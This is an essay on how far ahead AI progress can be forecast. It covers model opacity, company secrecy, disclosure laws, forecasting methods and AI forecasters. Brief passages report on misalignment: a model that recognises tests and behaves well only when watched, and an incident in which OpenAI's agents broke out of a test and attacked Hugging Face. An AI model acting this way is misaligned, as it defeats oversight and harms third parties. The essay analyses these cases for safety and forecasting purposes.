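Misalignment is when a model pursues aims that its developers and users didn't intend. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from the company's internal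 version of the report.

A model's limited abilities are a good reason to think it is safe today, but that reason weakens as abilities grow. A forecast that AI will still be safe in 2040 needs another reason, such as an understanding of what makes a model behave well. Anthropic's argument relies partly on experience with its earlier models, where it had found no severe hidden misalignment of the kind in question. The company also warns that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, in which case experience with weaker models would be a poor guide.

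This is why someone can be pleased with current models and still worry about later ones. Evan Hubinger wrote the original version of *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) for his colleagues at Anthropic. He thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried about alignment in the future.

### Why opacity matters more at long range

Forecasters who can't explain why a model has its abilities and habits can only assume that the patterns observed so far will continue. Next year's models will probably resemble this year's in design, training and use, so many of the patterns should hold, and forecasters will soon find out which ones don't. The patterns are less likely to hold in 2045, because by then developers may have changed the design and training many times, and people may have given AI new powers, such as control of a company's finances,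 that create new opportunities to misbehave.

Even fairly stable patterns become doubtful over a decade or two. Real patterns differ, but as an illustration, one with a 90% chance of surviving each year's changes has a 35% chance of surviving ten years and a 12% chance of surviving twenty. Forecasters who don't know what causes a pattern can't check whether a planned change would affect the cause, so they have to wait to see whether the pattern breaks.

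Model opacity alone doesn't make long-range forecasting impossible, because people successfully forecast many things they don't understand. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from a cycle of about 18 years, without any theory of gravity. Life insurers can estimate how many of their customers will die next year without knowing what will kill each one. Lunsford and West's simple models gave reasonable 25-year ranges for economic growth without explaining what causes it.

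The objection holds when a pattern has appeared in many past cases and the process behind it stays the same. The Babylonians' cycle kept working because the planets kept moving as they had before. Insurers can also average over millions of cases, but a new epidemic can still make their estimates wrong. Unlike an eclipse, a model's behaviour may also depend on whether anyone is watching.

Some quantities in AI can reasonably be forecast a year or two ahead without understanding the models, and their broad direction may be predictable for longer. Models' loss has followed scaling laws through large increases in computation, and an average over many tests is steadier than any single score. Forecasting without understanding the models is much harder to justify for a particular ability that no model has yet, or for the behaviour of a new kind of AI in a situation that nobody has tested. Most worries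 about 2045 involve such abilities or behaviour.

### What interpretability research could add

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Their work could improve measurements of existing models. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in those. In 1,000 tests, it would recognise 950 and misbehave in about five of the other 50. If researchers could tell from the model's internal activity which tests it had recognised, they could exclude those and get an estimate of 10% instead of 0.5%, which is twenty times too low. With only 50 tests left, the estimate would be rough, somewhere between 4% and 21%, but still far more accurate.

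Research on how training shapes a model could help forecasters predict how its successors will behave. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that most of the safety-related properties of Gemini models seem to come from the initial training on text combined with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, seemed to matter much less. If that is right, forecasters have more reason to worry about a change to the example answers than about an equally large change to the rewards.

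The finding surprised the team, which shows that even a model's developers can't assume they know where its behaviour comes from. The team also warns that the finding may not apply to other companies' models and may change in later versions of Gemini, so an explanation of one model can go out of date, as a trend can.

Long-range forecasts would gain more from a general theory of which abilities and tendencies a given training method produces. Lourie and colleagues want part of such a theory, an explanation of when scores scale predictably. The general theory would allow conditional forecasts, for example that if models are trained in a certain way, they will learn to hide their shortcuts. Researchers could check such forecasts on small models now.

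Even a complete theory of how AI models work wouldn't be enough to predict which methods developers will choose in 2045 or what people will use the models for. Understanding a system also doesn't always make it predictable. Meteorologists know the physics of the atmosphere well, but they can't say whether it will rain on a particular day two months from now, because small errors in today's measurements grow too fast.

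## How does company secrecy limit prediction?

AI companies don't fully understand how their models work, but they know a lot about them that outsiders don't. They know what their unreleased models can do, how much computation each model took, how much of their research AI now does, and which test results they left out of their announcements. Outside forecasters have to guess these things. Some wrong guesses shift a forecast by a few months, however distant its date, while others cause errors that grow the further ahead the forecast goes.

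### Unreleased models

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. They contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, 2026). Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

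Outsiders could therefore see that OpenAI had results for about one in eleven problems. But they couldn't give the model their own tasks, so they couldn't tell whether it was as far ahead in software or biology as in mathematics. They also didn't know when OpenAI had finished the model. If it was in the spring, the company might already have had a much better one by October.

Suppose ability doubles steadily every four months and the public sees each model six months late. The true level of ability is then 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times the level the public sees. A forecaster who assumes the public models are the latest ones will put every future date six months too late, whether that date is in 2027 or 2040, but a six-month error hardly matters for a distant forecast.

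The error grows if the delay or the pace changes. The table shows how late the forecast would be for targets three and twelve doublings above the public level if the forecaster simply extends the trend in public models.

| Inside the companies | Public level too low by | Error at 3 doublings | Error at 12 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress, delay always six months | 2.8 times | 6 months | 6 months |
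| Steady progress, delay grew from zero to six months over two years | 2.8 times | 10 months | 22 months |
| Delay always six months, but ability began doubling every two months half a year ago | 8 times | 12 months | 30 months |

In the second case, the growing delay hides some of the progress, so outsiders measure a doubling time of 5.3 months instead of four. In the third, they haven't yet seen any model from after the speed-up. If the delay instead shrank from six months to zero over two years, ability would seem to double every 3.2 months, and forecasters could mistake quicker releases for faster progress.

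We don't know how long companies delay releasing their models. Anthropic's staff used the Mythos preview before the company announced it in April 2026, and its arrival surprised outsiders. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, one forecaster reports having "completely failed to anticipate" the jump, which was equal to about six months of earlier progress on Anthropic's own capability index. Other gaps look small. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter compared two unnamed Anthropic models in a METR chart with public models of the same date and found differences equal to about three weeks of progress. Delays could grow, since a company has a reason to hold back its best models if it worries about misuse or gains a lot by using them for its own research.

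### Training compute

Forecasters use training compute to work out how fast algorithms are improving. If a model improves on earlier ones by more than its extra compute can explain, the rest of the gain must come from better methods or data. For most of the closed models that Costa checked, outsiders had no estimate of compute.

The estimates that outside forecasters do have can be wrong. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that publishing such figures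 has competitive downsides.

Suppose a new model performs as well as one that would have taken 10²⁸ operations to train with the methods of three years earlier. An outsider who thinks the new model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations will conclude that methods have become 20 times as efficient, which is a factor of 2.7 a year. If it really took 10²⁶, they have become 100 times as efficient, or a factor of 4.6 a year. Over ten years, the total gains implied by these two rates differ by a factor of more than 200.

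The outsider may still forecast total progress correctly for a while, because overestimating the growth in compute offsets underestimating algorithmic progress. But if a chip shortage or a treaty slows the growth in compute while algorithms keep improving, the outsider will expect progress to slow much more than it does. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user calls Kaplan's figure really bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One reply points out that Kaplan wrote "most", so Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

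Outsiders can also study algorithms directly, but only on small models and with published methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes and data from different years. They found that between 2019 and 2025 better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, and some methods help much more at large scale, so these figures may not apply to the biggest models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and he asks them to publish the data.

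### How much AI speeds up research

The most important secret for long-range forecasts may be how much AI speeds up the companies' own research, because that affects whether progress will keep accelerating. Anthropic has published some evidence. *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

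Even an accurate figure for productivity is hard to turn into a forecast. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. The company thought that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that a fivefold speed-up of the staff's work would be enough. If the staff's estimate was right, AI had already brought Anthropic close to doubling its pace on Redwood's view, but the company was still far from it on its own view.

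Companies can also leave out how close a result was to a threshold. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Someone who read only the public version couldn't tell whether the figure was 1.2 or 1.97. Ten years of progress at the old pace would take more than eight years at 1.2 times that pace, and about five years at 1.97 times.

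METR's own autumn estimate was also about two, but it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have little basis for choosing between these figures.

### Scores that companies choose to publish

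In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded it. In January 2025 Epoch AI said that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a set kept back for checking, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role.

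Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%. This doesn't show that OpenAI misused its access, because the company had released a different version of the model from the one it tested, and its own test may have used more computation or a different selection of problems. But respondents to AI Digest's survey had started from 24%, a figure no outsider could check at the time.

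Choosing which scores to publish can mislead forecasters even if every score is accurate. Suppose a new model is actually five points better than the last one on each of ten tests, but random variation moves each measured gain up or down by about three points. A company that publishes only its three best results will report an average gain of about eight points. Progress will seem to speed up when the company starts doing this, though the bias is roughly constant if it always does. Companies also drop tests for innocent reasons. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that they have stopped reporting MMLU, presumably because scores stopped improving. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly.

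### What outsiders learned from OpenAI's data

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reported the loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, for the company's models from GPT-3.5 onward. Outsiders had long wanted these figures, and Pachocki acknowledged that releasing them gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood.

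The data helped with the old question of whether pretraining had stopped producing gains. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, so most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. Pretraining then began to improve again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

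Outsiders disagree about what this means for the future. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then used two years of research at once, which would make the fast period a temporary catch-up. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it.

The fast trend can't last ten years. Loss has been falling by about 0.156 a year, and Pachocki expects important new abilities when it reaches about 0.7. At that pace, loss would reach zero, the lowest it can go, about four and a half years later.

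Loss also doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Forecasters can't simply compare loss across companies either. Davidmanheim (2026) says in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word, which makes their loss per piece look lower.

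### Do insiders forecast better?

Access to unreleased models should help insiders forecast the next few months. Company leaders' record is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

There is little sign that inside knowledge helps people predict distant dates. Pachocki, who has access to all of OpenAI's data, wrote of the abilities he expects next, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, working in the same organisation with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. The forecasts of AI company staff on the LEAP panel also differed little from those of other experts.

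Insiders may have commercial reasons besides attracting investors to shade what they say. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, argues that Anthropic's warnings of danger also serve its business, since slowing the whole industry would protect the companies already in front. Kaplan's statement about compute makes Anthropic look good by suggesting that it trains models more efficiently than people thought. But McCandlish used the same figures to argue for a lower legal threshold that would probably cover more of Anthropic's models, which makes it less likely that the company invented the figures.

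### Assessors inside the companies

Assessors who work inside a company can check its claims without publishing all its secrets. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on the assessment, these groups may see unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring records. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but says it doesn't meet that promise, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as much more restrictive than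 what Altman promised.

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers how these limits affected its conclusions.

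Early access matters because companies use models long before they release them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

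These arrangements do more to show whether current models are safe than to help anyone forecast 2040. The OpenAI assessments focus on alignment and monitoring. Apollo's team will stay for four months and Transluce's for six weeks, which is too short to establish a trend. Forecasters would gain more if companies reported the same measures for years. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

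Redacted findings can still be useful. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts to earlier dates because of METR's estimate, although Anthropic had withheld most of the key evidence. But assessments also take time, and METR published its review of Anthropic's mid-July models in November. If ability doubles every four months, it would have nearly doubled by then.

### Reporting duties

Forecasters get less information from the disclosures required by law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below that threshold. IT之家 reports that McCandlish said the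 threshold had also left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵.

The European Union's AI Act already requires companies to notify the European Commission when they train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Neither law makes companies tell the public how much computation they used to train a model or how much AI speeds up their research.

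### What full disclosure would leave uncertain

If every company published everything it knows, forecasters would know better where AI stands now and how fast it is improving. They could correct the six-month delay in the example above. But they still wouldn't know the future doubling time, because nobody inside the companies knows it either. In the earlier calculation for tasks that take a person ten years, the choice between a four-month and a seven-month doubling time moved the forecast date by 38 months.

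AI companies' internal data could narrow the estimates of how fast new ideas are getting harder to find. It couldn't show what happens once AI does all the research, because no company has reached that point. Even with this data, outsiders couldn't fully explain the models' behaviour, because the companies can't either.

Much about the world of 2050 would be hard to predict even if AI companies kept no secrets, because it depends on laws that governments haven't written, on how employers and voters respond to AI, and on companies that may not exist yet. Even an AI company's staff, who may know what they will train next year, haven't decided what to train in 2040.

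## Can better forecasting methods reach further ahead?

No forecasting method can reveal what AI companies will decide in 2040, but some errors in long-range forecasts come from how people forecast. Forecasters have little reason to work hard on a question about 2060 if nobody can reward a good answer, and their answers often contradict each other. Researchers have proposed remedies for both problems, and AI may soon do much of the forecasting.

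### Paying forecasters before the outcome is known

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) suggests splitting people with strong track records into two teams that can't talk to each other. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and closer predictions score higher. Someone who expects the other team to research the question carefully will do best by researching it too.

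Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other could also settle on an answer that takes little work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths for the next century. They could all say zero, all take 100 million from a quick web search, or all build a serious model and say 500 million. In each case, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that at least one of them always does the serious work, and that anyone who does it gets 500 million, they can win only by all giving that number.

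In June 2021 the researchers tested the method on 1,284 people, who answered ten questions about oil prices, COVID-19 cases and similar topics less than four weeks ahead. Some could win money for accuracy, others could win it for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a lottery. On the main measure, people rewarded for matching the superforecasters were as accurate as those rewarded for accuracy, and both groups beat the control group. On another measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, rewarding accuracy worked slightly better.

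This is good evidence that the method makes people try harder on short-range questions. But Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that the participants were predicting superforecasters rather than people like themselves. They may have assumed that the superforecasters would be close to the truth, which would give them a strong reason to answer honestly. Two equally skilled teams might behave differently.

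Lehmann also describes an experiment with a related method that paid players when their reports matched other players' in certain ways. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports, and people paid a fixed amount were more honest. That game was unusually easy to cheat, and telling the truth took no effort. Still, after reviewing more than 25 such methods, Lehmann concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend using them yet.

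Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using knowledge that others lack. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will usually find the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This reply works for an obscure article, but less well for an argument that most forecasters have read and rejected.

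In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. A participant who thought the chance was 50%, but knew the superforecasters' view and was paid for matching it, would have earned the most by answering 2.3%. Reciprocal scoring can make people work harder, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them share, and shared mistakes have been a large part of the problem in forecasting AI.

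### Markets that settle themselves

An ordinary prediction market pays traders when the outcome is known. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that can work without a known outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier predictions and add their own. After each prediction, the market has a small chance of closing. When it closes, the last prediction is used in place of the outcome, because the last trader has seen the most information.

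The other traders gain or lose according to whether they moved the market towards that last prediction:

payment = r × ln(new / old) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − new) / (1 − old))

Here r is the last prediction, "old" is the market's probability before the trader arrived, and "new" is the trader's own prediction. Suppose a trader moves the market from 20% to 30%, with payments in units of $100. The trader gains about $8 if the last prediction is 40%, but loses about $3 if it is 20%. Traders who arrive just before the close get a flat fee instead, because they might otherwise profit by misleading the last trader.

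Srinivasan and colleagues proved that no trader in a self-resolving market gains by lying if all the others are honest. The proof assumes that traders are rational, start from the same beliefs and each bring a separate piece of evidence. But people who forecast AGI start from very different beliefs about how AI works, and many read the same reports. Ordinary prediction markets need similar assumptions for the same guarantee, but traders who were wrong lose money when the outcome arrives. A self-resolving market would pay traders who made the same error as the last one. Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to test the design on real people.

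### Questions that a panel will settle

Some forecast questions are resolved by the judgment of a panel of experts at a later date. This lets forecasters ask about things that are hard to define precisely, such as AGI, and the panel will know much more by then than anyone knows now. But forecasters still have to wait for the answer, and the panellists may have changed their minds about what terms like "AGI" mean.

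Forecasts of what people will think are also easily mistaken for forecasts of what will happen. In 2025 the LEAP panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and forecast what share of the panel would choose each one, in December 2030, as the closest match to reality. On average, the experts expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of that scenario, but corrected its report after readers objected.

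The original wording was wrong in two ways. The rapid scenario could be the closest of the three even if much of it hadn't happened. And an expected share of votes isn't a probability. An expert who is certain that 23 out of 100 panellists will choose rapid progress will answer 23%, even though that gives it no chance of winning the vote. An expert who sees a 23% chance that all 100 will choose it, and otherwise expects none to, will also answer 23%, but thinks it has a 23% chance of winning.

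LEAP's later AGI question avoids this confusion by asking for the probability of a majority vote instead of the expected share of votes.

### Conditional trees

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) points out that forecasting dangers to humanity is hard partly because near-term signs of long-run outcomes are difficult to find. Forecasters can look for such signs with a conditional tree. They start with a distant question, list events that could happen in the next few years, and work out which would change their answer most.

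Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that AI will do most office work by 2050. The table shows three events that might happen by 2028, with invented probabilities. The last column is the average size of the change in the forecast, weighted by how likely each event is to happen or not.

| Event by 2028 | Chance if AI will do most office work by 2050 | Chance if it won't | Forecast after a yes | Forecast after a no | Average change |
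|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI beats today's best test scores | 95% | 90% | 41% | 25% | 2 points |
| AI runs a small firm at a profit for a year | 60% | 20% | 67% | 25% | 19 points |
| AI replaces all the staff of a large bank | 5% | 0.1% | 97% | 39% | 2 points |

The figures come from Bayes' rule. For the small firm, the chance of a yes is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 36%. Two thirds of that (0.24 out of 0.36) comes from the case in which AI will do most office work, so the forecast after a yes is 67%.

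The small firm is by far the most useful event to watch. Higher test scores are likely whatever happens later, so they are weak evidence about 2050. The bank would be almost conclusive evidence, but it has only a 2% chance of happening by 2028. The forecaster builds the rest of the tree by starting from the 67% and the 25% and looking for later events that would change each of them.

The tree's reliability depends on the probabilities in it. If AI had a 50% chance of running the small firm even in a world where it never does most office work, a yes should raise the forecast to only 44%. Nobody can check that 50% against a record of similar cases. Even the most useful question may not help much. The best ones in the eight-week adversarial collaboration on AI risk would have closed only about one point of a twenty-point gap.

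Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that better methods may improve only forecasts that look one to five years ahead, but they argue that even this could save a great many lives. A conditional tree fits that aim because it could help a government notice in 2028 that it should revise its forecast for 2050, without making the forecast it made in 2026 much more accurate.

People can also misread a conditional forecast as a forecast of cause and effect. Karger and colleagues give the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments are more likely to impose them when many people are dying, so a forecaster may expect more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if they believe masks save lives.

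The same thing could happen with an AI treaty. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out dangerous or fairly safe. If it is dangerous, governments have a 60% chance of signing a treaty, and signing cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%. If it is fairly safe, they have a 10% chance of signing, and signing cuts the risk from 2% to 1%. The treaty halves the risk in both cases. Yet the overall chance of catastrophe is 8.7% if they sign and 7.5% if they don't, because they mostly sign when AI is dangerous.

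Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by asking forecasters to assume that a government adopts the policy immediately and nothing else changes. They had two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters use reciprocal scoring to rank 13 COVID-19 policies under this assumption. The teams' estimates were fairly similar, but nobody can observe what would have happened under policies that governments didn't adopt.

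### Consistency checks

A consistency check tests whether a set of forecasts can all be right. Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance by 2040 and a 25% chance by 2050 has made a mistake, because AGI that arrives by 2040 has also arrived by 2050. We can show without waiting for either date that answering 27.5% both times would score better whatever happens. The table compares the total Brier scores for the two pairs of answers.

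| What happens | 30% and 25% | 27.5% and 27.5% |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2040 | 1.0525 | 1.0513 |
| AGI between 2040 and 2050 | 0.6525 | 0.6013 |
| No AGI by 2050 | 0.1525 | 0.1513 |

The revised forecasts score better in every case. More generally, whenever a set of probabilities breaks the rules of probability, some other set gets a better total Brier score whatever happens.

Consistency checks can involve several questions at once. A forecaster might give a 40% chance of AGI by 2040, a 50% chance of a catastrophe if AGI arrives by then, and a 5% chance of both. These forecasts contradict each other, because the first two imply a 20% chance of both.

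When two forecasts fail a consistency check, at least one must be wrong, but the check doesn't show which. AI researchers' forecasts fail because their date for AI being able to do every task is 69 years from their date for every occupation, and they could have fixed this by moving either date. Forecasts can also be consistent and badly wrong. A person who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2040 and 2% by 2050 passes the test, and so does one who says 60% and 80%. Consistency checks are an easy way to remove careless errors, which matter most when forecasters answer many related questions, but they add no information about AI.

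### AI forecasters

AI systems can answer thousands of related questions in the time a team of people needs for a few, and on short-range questions the best systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. The main evidence for their accuracy comes from ForecastBench, a continuous test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its questions come from prediction markets, forecasting websites, and databases of things like share prices and economic statistics.

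In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for news, makes forecasts with several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap like the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time.

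The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, criticises this in *Not So Fast*. It also says some systems may be copying market prices, which ForecastBench can supply with a question. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

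In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the market prices they were given. None had, after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is necessary because, with so many forecasters, a few dozen would appear to beat the prices by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. So the two may be equally accurate on these questions, but neither has been shown to be more accurate than the market.

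Metaculus makes a more direct comparison by having ten professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the AI systems, or bots. The table shows how the best bots have scored against them as a team. A score of zero would be a tie. The figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bots' score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
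| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The professionals' lead of 0.26 points in summer 2026 was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), but that doesn't prove the two teams were equal. For the spring, *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% range from a 4.9-point lead for the professionals to a 2.4-point lead for the bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Still, the bots had clearly improved a lot since mid-2025.

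All of this evidence concerns the near future. ForecastBench adds a system to its main ranking 50 days after the system submits forecasts, and the questions in Metaculus's spring tournament resolved within about five months. No comparable results exist for AI forecasts five or ten years ahead, so nobody knows how quickly AI forecasters become less accurate as they forecast further ahead, or whether their accuracy declines faster than people's.

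There are reasons to expect AI forecasters to lose some of their advantage on distant questions. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many superforecasters think AI does well on questions with plenty of data, such as weather, sport and finance, and worse on geopolitical questions with little data. Superforecasters have an interest in saying so, but distant questions about AI do have very little data. Even a much more accurate forecaster can't predict the random shocks that build up over ten years.

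### Why tests on past events can mislead

Asking a current AI model to forecast 2026 as if it were 2016 isn't a reliable way for researchers to avoid the wait, because the model was probably trained on text about what happened since then. Telling it to ignore that information doesn't reliably work. If it can search the web, it may find pages that were updated after the event but still carry the old date. Even the choice of questions can give away the answer, because people are more likely to write a question about an obscure virus if it later caused an epidemic.

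A small leak of answers can make a model's forecasts look much more accurate. Suppose a model's true average Brier score is 0.10, but the answers to a fifth of the questions have leaked to it and it scores zero on those. Its average will be 0.08. That improvement is as large as the gap between the best AI model and superforecasters on ForecastBench in October 2025.

ForecastBench avoids the problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Epoch AI notes that the answers therefore can't be in a model's training data. But testing ten-year forecasts this way takes ten years. Researchers could instead train a new model only on text written before 2016 and ask it about the following decade. They would have to make sure that no later text had slipped in, and the result would apply only to that model, which might forecast much better or worse than today's models.

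### Forecasting scientific advances

One test suggests that knowing science doesn't make AI models good at predicting it. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a set of questions called CUSP from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. They tested six models, the newest being GPT-5.4, mainly on advances that came after each model's training data ended.

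GPT-5.4 was right 79% of the time when choosing which of four methods would lead to an advance, but only 49% of the time when predicting whether a particular advance would happen by a given date. The best model on the second task scored 53%, which is lower than the 57% it would have scored by answering no every time. Models also predicted dates that were too late. For example, GPT-5.4 predicted that researchers would demonstrate a new way to strengthen opioid painkillers in November 2029, but they had done it by December 2025.

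These results are weaker evidence about foresight than they appear. For the yes-or-no questions, the researchers made false findings by altering real ones, so a model had to notice whether a detail was wrong. GPT-5.4 was right only about 50% of the time even on advances published before its training data ended, so its low score on later advances may have little to do with predicting the future.

The choice of advances in the test also partly explains the late dates. All of them had happened by March 2026, only seven months after GPT-5.4's training data ended. If an advance is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten years, five years is a sensible central guess. But in a test that includes only advances from the first two years, that guess will be about four years too late on average. The models may still be too cautious, but the test can't show by how much.

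The researchers also let the models search for scientific work from before the training cutoff. This helped but did not close the gap, so missing information was only part of the problem.

### What AI forecasters have yet to show

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asks how much of AI forecasters' success on ordinary questions will carry over to other kinds. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The experts Alexander spoke to thought that AI had improved since then but was still worse at these questions than top superforecasters. Conditional trees consist of such questions, so AI may not yet be able to build good trees.

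AI could help with questions about cause and effect because it can consider many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel to consider but manageable for a machine. To test this, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with history. But a game has fixed rules, and much of the difficulty in forecasting the 2040s is that AI may change how research and the economy work.

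Alexander leaves open whether AI can forecast AI progress, but the early signs are poor. He writes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated that progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved one in September. AI forecasters learn from human writing, including forecasts, so they may have picked up the same wrong assumptions.

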